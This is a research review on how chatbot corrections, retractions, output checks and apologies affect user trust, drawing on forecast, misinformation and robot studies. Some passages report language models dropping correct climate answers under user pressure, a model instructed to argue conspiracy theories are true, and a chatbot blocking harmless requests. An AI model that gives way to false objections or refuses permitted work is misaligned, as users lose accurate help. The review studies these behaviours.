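The published d values are 0.79 for inaccuracy and 0.24 for inconsistency. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing the gaps by the ordinary standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary, gives only 0.48 and 0.16. The published figures are probably higher because each person rated every kind of forecast, which lets researchers set aside differences between trusting and wary people. By either calculation, inaccuracy had about three times the effect of inconsistency.

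| Experiment | People analysed | Effect of inaccuracy (d) | Effect of inconsistency (d) | Effect of inconsistency before the outcome (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

In the first experiment, some of the changes were only 1 inch, and half of them did not cross the 6-inch line, so they did not affect the decision. In the second, every change was 2 inches, but half still did not cross the line. In the third, every change crossed it, and the effect of inconsistency was much closer to the effect of inaccuracy. People therefore seem to mind a change more when it affects what they should do, as a change in a dose does.

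The average ratings after the outcome show how people reacted to each combination:

| Forecasts | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and accurate | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and accurate | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and inaccurate | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and inaccurate | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

In all three experiments, people who knew the outcome trusted changed, accurate forecasts more than unchanged, inaccurate ones, although the difference in the third was small and not statistically significant. A provider that corrects an error it finds resembles the first kind of forecast, and one that leaves the error in place resembles the second. Before they learned the outcome, however, people trusted unchanged forecasts more than changed ones (3.33 versus 3.01 in the third experiment), so a provider could keep undeserved trust by hiding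 its revisions from users who never discover the errors.

The ratings before the outcome are also the better measure of how much people dislike the change itself. If a forecast changes and ends up right, the earlier one must have been wrong, so part of the fall from 3.70 to 3.21 may be a reaction to Monday's error. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest this as one reason inconsistency mattered more after the outcome. But even before the outcome, people could work out that two different forecasts can't both be right, so the experiments can't completely separate dislike of a change from dislike of the error it reveals.

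The changes also made people more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, participants advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. A parent who read the leaflet after seeing the dose change would be cautious in the same way.

People mostly followed the newer forecast. In the third experiment, each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.79 inches, compared with 0.13 for an extra inch in Monday's. This preference wasn't justified, because Monday's forecast was right as often as Tuesday's when the two differed in the main rounds. Participants may have relied on their experience of real forecasts, which usually improve as the day approaches. Chatbot users who make the same assumption would accept a rewrite whether it fixed an error or introduced one, as the second view predicts.

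People showed little sign of growing distrust. Each of four fictitious forecasting companies supplied forecasts for six rounds in a row, and in the main rounds its forecasts either always changed or never did. Trust showed a significant trend over the rounds in only one of the 24 blocks the researchers examined. They suggest that people blamed the forecast rather than the company. However, they asked how much people trusted "this week's forecasts", which could miss a loss of trust in the company.

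### When a change raised trust

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the task with more realistic forecasts. The 398 students in the analysis saw 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them unaltered records from a 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States. Half of the students also saw the probability of at least 6 inches of snow.

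Inconsistency between the forecasts slightly raised trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust again. Each extra inch of change between the forecasts raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%, while each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15%.

The surprising result may be due to the particular storm. Most of the changes were increases, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast had predicted, so the change was in the right direction. Only 31% of the changes crossed the 6-inch line. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest, more generally, that a change alerts people to uncertainty and makes a later error seem less wrong. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers let the forecasts vary naturally.

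Adding probabilities raised average trust from 3.82 to 3.99, softened the effect of errors and strengthened the positive effect of changes. Half of the participants in the first snow experiment had also seen probabilities, without any significant benefit, but those probabilities were useless because at least 6 inches fell half the time, whatever chance the forecast gave. In the later experiment, the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often heavy snow fell. A chatbot could likewise preserve some trust by warning users that its answer might change, but probably only if its warnings were reliable.

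### Why a chatbot's answer differs from a forecast

People expect weather forecasts to change because new information arrives as a storm approaches. When a chatbot states the safe interval between doses of a painkiller and corrects it four seconds later, the safe interval hasn't changed, so changing an answer may damage trust in a chatbot more than trust in a forecaster.

Participants in the snow experiments also learned the outcome within moments, whereas a parent who gives the right dose may never find out what the wrong one would have done. The ratings participants gave before seeing the outcome therefore better reflect a chatbot user's position, although they had learned from the outcomes of earlier rounds.

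The forecasts told participants how much snow to expect, while a chatbot often tells people what to do. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may be less tolerant of changes in advice. They cite field research on Hurricane Katrina suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders led some African American residents of New Orleans to take the threat less seriously and stay. The snow experiments also always replaced one forecast with another, so they provide no evidence on deletion, which can leave the user without an answer.

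### Contradictions within a chatbot's answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some participants became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer. One said, "I don't trust it as much", and submitted a different answer. Another noticed that ChatGPT had changed the debut date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, so they asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

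The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of all its answers came with an explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations with ChatGPT, and three of the 12 for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half.

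People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. They also rated the contradictory explanations as weaker justifications (5.13 versus 5.59 out of 7). The contradictions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by cancelling the persuasive effect of explaining, since people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation at all.

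The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't choose which explanations would contain contradictions. Those questions may have differed in other ways, such as how believable their wrong answers were. The contradictions also included the information people needed to find the right answer. Anyone who divided 213 by 430 had a reason to reject Theta's claim, whether or not they disliked inconsistency. No correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers that did.

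Theta's population figures conflicted with its wrong answer, which helped some people reject that answer. An appended correction also shows users two conflicting statements, but it tells them which one to believe. A rewrite or deletion removes the conflict. If Theta had changed its figures to fit the wrong answer, people would have lost that clue.

### Showing several answers at once

Showing several answers to the same question can reveal inconsistency without withdrawing any of them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all university students, a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers together, and another ten with colours marking their similarities. The researchers told participants to imagine they had asked the model the same question ten times.

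If people dislike inconsistency in itself, answers that disagree should lower their trust. The experiment found no statistically significant effects, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one, and the amount of disagreement depended on the question. In interviews, some people who had asked who invented the light bulb took agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability. One participant said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also thought the different answers showed how knowledgeable the model was.

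Most answers to a question can agree and still be wrong. One of the questions was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. In the set of ten answers without colours, eight began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family, so a user who trusted the majority would have been wrong. One of those eight also contained reasoning that led to Clarissa, with no acknowledgement that the answer had changed. Rejecting it for contradicting itself would have meant rejecting its correct conclusion.

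### When a user's objection changes a right answer

Sometimes a change should lower trust. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a parent to leave six hours between doses, the parent objects that a neighbour takes the tablets every two hours, and the chatbot agrees. It has dropped a right answer without good reason, but on screen the reversal can look just like a correction added after a wrong answer.

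UNESCO and University College London presented research on AI models that reverse their answers at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. They tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly but often abandoned established facts when a user disagreed.

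Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) gives more detail about an experiment in which researchers obtained correct answers from 15 models and then challenged those answers repeatedly. Every model eventually adopted a user's incorrect view at least once, though not necessarily on every answer. The experiment doesn't show how often reversals happen in ordinary conversations.

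The result seems to conflict with Lachenmaier and colleagues' finding that some models kept nearly all their right answers to solvable maths problems. But those researchers only asked "Are you sure?", while the climate researchers disagreed and kept pressing. A model can also rework a maths problem, which it can't do with most climate facts. The content of the objection may matter too. Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure* describes a Google DeepMind and University College London study in which models quickly lost confidence when given a convincing counterargument, even a false one.

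Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment on whether users can tell a genuine correction from a case where the chatbot gives up a right answer because they objected. Users do know whether they gave the chatbot any new evidence, which is one clue. But a user who objects to a right answer usually believes something false, so the reversal will look to them like a correction. Sen and Lee's participants thought Drew was honest for correcting itself, and users might also think a chatbot is honest when it changes its answer to agree with them.

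How much a change reveals depends on how well the chatbot separates good objections from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users object to 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. (These figures are invented.)

| How often the chatbot gives way | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers dropped | Share of changes that drop a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
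| 50% of the time, whether right or wrong | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 10% when right, 80% when wrong | 9 | 48 | 16% |

Of the 150 answers that users objected to, 60% were right. If the chatbot changes half of these answers regardless of whether they are right, 60% of the answers it changes are also right, so a change isn't evidence for or against the user's objection. If it mostly changes wrong answers, a change is good evidence that the user was right to object. The user may see the same apology in both cases and can't tell from one conversation which kind of chatbot they have.

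Bot Mutiny advises readers to ask for a source and check both versions of the answer against it. Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Participants chose whether to open the links, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

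## Does it matter when the correction comes?

A user who never checks an answer elsewhere may learn that it was wrong only if the chatbot corrects it. If the chatbot does tell the parent about the wrong dose, it might do so after four seconds or an hour, and before or after somebody has swallowed the tablets. The error might come in the parent's first conversation with the chatbot or their hundredth. Different experiments are relevant to each of these timing differences, but none involved deleting or rewriting a streamed answer.

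### Why retracted information keeps its influence

People often keep using information after learning it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard demonstration, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started in a closet. Some students read that the closet had held flammable materials, and later that it had been empty. The others read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the false message referred to the materials more often when explaining the fire.

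In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) found the same effect in 44 French speakers. They also describe an earlier attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers, in which the comparison group learned that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. That group mentioned the paint and gas as often as the people who had read the false message. A correction that repeats a false claim may therefore introduce it to someone who missed it the first time, such as a parent who looked away for those four seconds.

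In Johnson and Seifert's study, people reading a story about a fire drew as many conclusions from a false message when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later in the story. Giving them a different cause for the fire did reduce the message's influence.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, give two explanations for why a retracted claim can keep influencing readers, and both could be true. One is that readers build a mental picture of the event and don't fully revise it. Removing the false cause leaves a gap, and readers who have nothing to fill it with tend to keep the false cause. The other is that readers remember both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind more easily.

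The first explanation suggests that deletion is a weak way to correct an error. A parent who sees the answer vanish still needs a figure for dosing, and "two hours" is the only one they have. A rewrite or an appended correction gives them "six hours" instead. Even so, Hey and colleagues report that an alternative explanation often doesn't remove the effect completely. The experiments also concern the causes of events, from which readers draw further conclusions, so a single figure may be easier to replace.

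Hey and colleagues tested whether it matters when people learn how credible a source is. Their 435 participants read a news report about the closure of a waterworks, in which one source made a claim and another retracted it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Credible sources had more influence when participants knew who they were before reading their statements, but not when they found out afterwards. If chatbot users behave in the same way, a label saying that an answer is still unchecked needs to appear before the answer. The label probably won't be enough by itself, since *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that even a detailed warning at the outset only weakened misinformation's continued influence.

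Another problem is that a rewrite usually doesn't mention the text it replaced. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read 12 news stories. In one story, the first passage blamed a fire on arson. The second passage either left that claim alone, blamed lightning without mentioning arson, or blamed lightning and reminded readers that early reports of arson had been wrong. Both corrections made readers less likely to reason from the false cause, but the one with the reminder worked better. It also helped them remember the true cause. A parent who had read "two hours" might therefore be less likely to keep relying on that figure if the chatbot pointed out the change to "six hours" than if it made the change silently.

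### Corrections before, during and after reading

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections shown at three different times. In two experiments with 2,683 people in total, participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, some saw it just after rating the headline, and a comparison group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

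| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more (first experiment), 5.7% fewer (second) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Brashier and colleagues think a tag that comes afterwards works as feedback, because the reader has already made a judgement and learning whether it was right makes the tag easier to remember. Chatbot users seldom stop to judge a sentence before the next one arrives, so they may get less of this benefit.

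The advantage of waiting also came mainly from the true headlines. For false headlines alone, tags shown after reading did not differ significantly in effect from tags shown with the headline. A chatbot that corrects its errors doesn't usually mark its right answers as true, so the 25.3% figure probably overstates what an appended correction would achieve.

The experiment also doesn't give providers a reason to show errors first and correct them later, because every participant saw every false headline. Brashier and colleagues point out that it would be better if people never saw them, since a single exposure makes a false headline seem truer. Unlike a tag placed before the headline, holding text back until it passes a check avoids that exposure.

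An earlier experiment found that immediate corrections worked slightly better than delayed ones, but not for everyone. For *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, Garrett and Weeks gave 574 Americans a blog post in 2011 with false claims about who could see electronic health records. One group saw the false claims marked in red, with a fact-check below. Another read the unmarked post, spent three minutes comparing pictures, and then read the same fact-check. A third saw no correction until the study ended.

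The immediate correction worked slightly better overall, but only because of people who were already inclined to reject the claims. People whose attitudes the claims supported became more distrustful of the source when the correction was immediate, and ended up believing much the same as people who saw no correction. Timing was not the only difference, since only one of the two corrections marked the false sentences. The parent has no stake in a two-hour interval and would probably accept an immediate correction, but a user who has argued for a neighbour's dosing schedule might resist it.

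The effect of a correction tends to fade, whenever it arrives. In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but the effect had largely gone within two weeks, though reminders made it last longer. A parent who uses the painkiller again next month may have to rely on memory, but an appended correction at least leaves the original and corrected figures in the conversation for them to find.

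### Corrections from a language model

All of these experiments concern news and stories. The nearest test with a chatbot suggests that a thorough correction can undo a false belief completely, at least for a while. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a language model. For some participants, the researchers instructed the model to argue that the theory was true. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, these conversations raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

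The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in a later study, who used the standard GPT-4o, began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

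This result may not contradict the continued influence effect, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Costello and colleagues asked people how much they believed a claim just after telling them it was false. Johnson and Seifert looked at whether a claim still influenced how people explained an event, which it can do even when they would deny the claim if asked. The second conversation also did far more than a chatbot does when it changes a figure. Everyone who had been misled received it at the same point, so the study can't show whether an earlier or later correction would have worked better. Sen and Lee didn't vary the timing of their corrections either.

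Before the correction, the misleading conversations had raised people's trust in generative AI by about half a point on a 7-point scale, slightly more than among people whose AI had argued against the theory. Users who haven't discovered an error can therefore trust AI more than they did before, and a later correction gives them more time to act on that trust.

The closest evidence on delays of a few seconds concerns explanations. Sun and colleagues showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions along with its reasoning, which appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the user pressed a button. Average trust in the information was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5, respectively, with no significant difference. The content of the reasoning mattered more than its timing. Deliberate mistakes in it, such as placing Miami in California, lowered trust from 4.09 to 3.81. Trust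 was also lower with a sentence expressing doubt (3.75) than with one expressing certainty (4.14).

With only about 23 people for each way of showing the rationale, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of timing. The answer never changed, so a delayed rationale did not contradict anything the user had read. The result gives no reason to think that a delay of a few seconds matters in itself. Together with Johnson and Seifert's finding, it suggests that correcting an error sooner helps mainly when it keeps the user from reading the error at all.

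### Repairing trust before the next decision

Experiments with robots more closely resemble the situation of a user who has already followed bad advice, because readers of news stories didn't have to act on what they read. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had people follow a guide robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. For most participants, the robot took a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the same robot to an unmarked exit or follow a sign to another exit about as far away.

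In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier taken a direct route to the meeting room, but only 24% did if it had taken a roundabout one. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if it came on arrival at the meeting room. The same messages worked when the robot displayed them during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that 40% of participants followed the robot after an early message and 79% after a late one.

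The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the early and late apologies could have been due to chance. The promises also differed in wording, since the early one was about "next time" and the late one about "this time". Robinette and colleagues suggest that people discount a promise about an occasion that may never come.

A third message, "This exit is closer", contained no admission of error. Significantly more people followed the robot when it displayed this message than when it displayed nothing, although its exit was no closer. They accepted the claim without checking it. A well-timed message can therefore restore reliance even if it is false, which supports the view that visible repair can create trust that a system hasn't earned.

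Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment to find out why timing mattered. In some versions, they shortened the survey between the mistake and the emergency. In others, they removed the emergency and asked people to leave the building.

| Version | Followed the robot after an early message | Followed the robot after a late message |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 23% | 70% |
| Emergency, shorter survey | 33% | 58% |
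| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The large gap in the first row is statistically significant. Shortening the survey narrowed it, as one would expect if people gradually forget both the mistake and the apology, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Without an emergency, the timing of the message made no significant difference. Most chatbot questions are not emergencies, so timing may matter less for them. The results describe only people who noticed the message, because the researchers excluded the 234 of 558 participants who failed to identify it afterwards.

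*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes a proposal by Pak and Rovira that may explain these results. They suggest that an apology's effect on trust depends on how soon afterwards trust is measured, not on how soon the apology follows the mistake. If so, a correction within a chatbot's answer should have most influence on the parent's next decision, how many tablets to take. It should have less influence on whether they ask the chatbot about another medicine next month, when they may remember the wrong dose better than the correction. A correction that arrives after someone has taken the tablets can't prevent the mistake, but it can still include advice to get help.

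*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation given at the moment trust fell. In a firefighting game, 38 people worked with a robot that, halfway through, declined to help them. It displayed either "I'm busy" or a message that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
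|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. A provider that measured trust only in the seconds after a deletion could therefore wrongly conclude that explaining the deletion had no value.

Webb and colleagues chose this moment partly because they read Robinette's experiment as showing that repair works best during a violation of trust, but the late messages in that experiment came during the emergency, after the robot's mistake was over. Nobody in the firefighting game received the explanation later, so the game can't show which moment is best, only that an early message can work. The robot refused for a good reason and returned to help after 30 seconds, so players had evidence of its goodwill beyond what it said. An output check may also delete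 an answer for a good reason, but the user often gets no later sign that the reason was real.

### Errors early and late in the relationship

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that a late error could damage trust more than an early one, even though a new user has no record of good answers to weigh against an early error. They asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators, and showed them 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, the last, or somewhere in between. Every mistake was a false alarm about a harmless image, and some were more serious than others. An output check makes the same kind of mistake when it causes a false retraction.

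Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the AI made a serious mistake on that image, compared with 3.35 when it made a minor one there. Averaged over both kinds of mistake, trust was similar after early mistakes (3.11) and late ones (3.01). Individual groups differed significantly only among the people who imagined military work. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the evidence that serious mistakes do more harm at the end became weaker (p = 0.08).

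The design favours early errors, because people who saw one then watched the AI classify 13 images correctly before they gave a rating. One participant first thought it a "bad AI tool" but came to think it surprisingly good. People who saw the error last had no chance to change their minds. Their ratings may reflect trust just after a mistake rather than the lasting harm a late mistake does.

Other findings conflict. A student project presented at the Berlin University Alliance also found higher trust after an early error than a late one, but no difference in how far people followed the AI's advice. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* instead reports that early errors reduce trust more than late ones, even if the system performs well afterwards. Its summary gives no figures, so it's hard to tell whether the results differ because of the task, the errors or when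 the researchers measured trust.

Repeated ratings avoid part of this problem because they show both the fall in trust and its recovery. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

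Trust fell at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more and more slowly. The general form of such a curve is:

trust after *n* right answers = a + b × ln(*n*)

Here *a* is trust after the first right answer and *b* sets the speed of recovery. Each doubling of *n* adds the same amount of trust, so going from one right answer to two restores as much as going from eight to sixteen. Participants had 17 questions left after the error, enough for about four doublings. A fifth would have required 32 right answers, and many people ask a chatbot fewer questions than that in one sitting.

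Ratings of the individual answers recovered much faster than trust in the model. Participants could evidently recognize a good answer while staying wary of the model. Some wariness was reasonable, since they had learned that the model could be wrong. But it got 19 of the 20 questions right, so people who stayed distrustful for most of the session may have given one error too much weight.

Each participant also received one of three aids: confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three, but the study had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether the aids helped. None of the aids corrected the wrong answer.

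Martell and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that early errors may do irrevocable damage, because every participant saw the error at the same point and the session ended after 20 questions. Trust that follows a logarithmic curve also keeps rising, however slowly, though only for users who stay to see the later answers.

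## Does it matter who corrects the answer and what reason is given?

If an AI gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine and the answer then disappears, the parent usually can't see what removed it. The model may have corrected itself, the company may have censored the answer, or a separate safeguard may have caught a dangerous mistake. A parent who thinks the model corrected itself may trust it more, while one who suspects censorship may trust the company less.

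Parents' beliefs about who corrected an answer and why matter for oversight because a check covers only some errors and some products. A parent who thinks the model corrected itself could rely on the same model in another app that has no check. Another parent might mistake a useful check for censorship and look for a chatbot without one.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people divide their trust between a human adviser and the AI that corrects the adviser. The 157 participants played students planning their courses for a semester, and each went through one simulated conversation with a course adviser. In half of the versions, the student chose valid courses, while in the other half the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice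 at first.

The versions also differed in how the problem was found. One adviser found it alone by checking a rule book. Another consulted an AI assistant, which found it. In the remaining versions, the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and participants had no way to check the courses themselves.

Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

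| How the adviser worked | No error | Error, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Called on the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI watched automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Errors significantly lowered every measure of trust in the adviser, even though someone always corrected them. When the adviser worked alone, trust fell from 84.6 to 63.9 out of 100. Errors explained 13% of the variation in how expert the adviser seemed, compared with 6% for integrity and 4% for goodwill, so participants mostly treated them as failures of competence.

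The last column of the table suggests that the AI reduced the damage, especially when it monitored automatically, but the differences between the three ways of working were not statistically significant. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of this kind, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Participants who saw the AI correct the adviser's errors rated it about the same as those who saw it with nothing to correct, and the difference in trust was not significant. Trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell significantly on two of the three questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows both that the process can recover from a mistake and that the adviser needed help.

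They also report Bayesian tests, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. These favoured no difference between the AI that the adviser called on and the one that watched automatically. No Bayesian test covered the finding that catching errors earned the AI no trust. That finding rests on a non-significant result from the 109 people who saw an AI, so a small gain remains possible.

Sen and Lee thought that when a web page or a second chatbot corrected Drew, people blamed Drew for the error and credited the other source. In the course-planning experiment, people also blamed the adviser, but they didn't clearly credit anyone. Self-correction also showed no clear advantage there, although it had helped Drew. The adviser who found the error alone scored lowest on overall trust and likely reuse, but the differences between the three advisers were not statistically significant. People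 may expect an adviser to know the rules already, so they could trust an adviser less for having to look them up.

### What carries over to an output check

Much like the student, a chatbot user deals with one party, often can't verify what it says, and may see another system step in. If people blame whoever they are dealing with, the parent will blame the model for the wrong dose and give the check little credit. A visible check could then make a chatbot safer without making users trust it more.

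But the student could tell the adviser and the AI apart, whereas the parent may see the model and the check as a single product. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team may therefore be the better guide, and those fell slightly after a corrected error. People may also judge a model differently from a human adviser who makes the same mistake.

The mistakes also differed. The adviser overlooked an invalid choice the student had made, while the chatbot itself gave the wrong dose. The AI assistant was always right when it intervened, but an output check sometimes deletes correct answers. Users who noticed this would have good reason to trust the check less.

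The experiment also had no group in which an error went uncorrected, so it can't show whether correcting an error did more for trust than leaving it alone. Every student received a valid schedule, so it can't show how people react to a deletion that leaves them with nothing. Kim and colleagues used participants' trust ratings to infer whom they held responsible, rather than asking them directly.

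### How users divide the blame

*Who's Sorry Now* asked 162 people to rate how much control chatbots have over their own actions and how responsible chatbots are for the consequences. The average rating was 2.53 out of 7. In their explanations, 39% described chatbots as programmed code, 31% pointed to the people who make or use them, and 30% described them as machines without consciousness. Many of them would probably not accept "the AI made a mistake" as a full explanation of who was responsible.

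*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, in chatbots. Earlier research on ordinary interfaces had found that people overwhelmingly blame the company. Participants in this chatbot study blamed the company, the model or themselves, and they were more likely to blame the model or themselves when they hadn't noticed the manipulation or thought it was normal. Some saw warnings that the AI could be wrong as the company's attempt to avoid blame. Users could be just as suspicious of a notice that accompanies a deletion.

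Users may also recognise a safeguard but doubt its purpose. In interviews reported in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions suspected that safety rules did more to protect the company's image or limit its legal liability than to protect users. These people had formed relationships with chatbots, and some had tried to report harm, so they may be more suspicious than someone who asks a chatbot about a painkiller.

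How an intervention is done seems to affect whether people think it is legitimate. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response. The user's imagined motive explained less than 0.1%, although the motive is what would normally justify a refusal.

A model can also assign the blame itself. *The Violation State* (2026) describes conversations in which ChatGPT blocked harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen, because of earlier requests in the same conversation. ChatGPT acknowledged this in 13 of the 30 affected conversations. In one, it wrote, "The system is being overly cautious".

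That explanation presents the model as separate from the check and on the user's side. It may have been accurate in this case, but a model could produce the same sentence about a check that was right, which could turn the user against a useful safeguard. January Labs' library creates the opposite problem by presenting a check's objection as the model's own. In both cases, the user infers who made the decision from text that may not describe what happened.

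### Which apology people prefer

The main experiment in *Who's Sorry Now* compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory apology also said what caused the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, pointed out a chatbot's mistakes. For each of three mistakes, they saw every pair of apologies and chose one from each pair.

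| Mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a booking | The chatbot had not allowed for the time zone | Explanatory preferred to both others, and empathic to rote |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who likes problem-solving | Stereotypes in the training data | Empathic preferred to both others |
| Invented academic reference | The chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking | No significant preference |

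People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and about half of those who chose one said they liked getting a reason. But 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the biased career advice, where some participants thought the chatbot was using its training data to justify itself. Among people who chose a rote apology, 61% liked that it was short.

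The time zone explanation applied only to that mistake, whereas the explanation for the invented reference could apply to almost any chatbot mistake. This may be why people liked the first explanation but had no clear preference for the second. The experiment can't confirm this, because the mistakes also differed in other ways. Participants said they would trust the chatbot to be right next time significantly more after the booking error than after either of the other errors.

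The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether they relied on the chatbot appropriately afterwards. There was no group without an apology, so even the most popular kind may have done nothing for trust. Every apology also came with a successful correction, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the new answer is wrong too. In that case, a good explanation could make the wrong answer more convincing.

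It may also matter whether an apology accepts the blame. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites research in which robots regained more trust after failures of competence by blaming themselves than by blaming something else. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found a more complicated pattern. Over 60 rounds, participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicines in a simulated hospital or to steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time and displayed a message after each failure. From people's choices, the researchers estimated how likely they were to move between high and low trust:

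| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, robot denied fault and blamed something else | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

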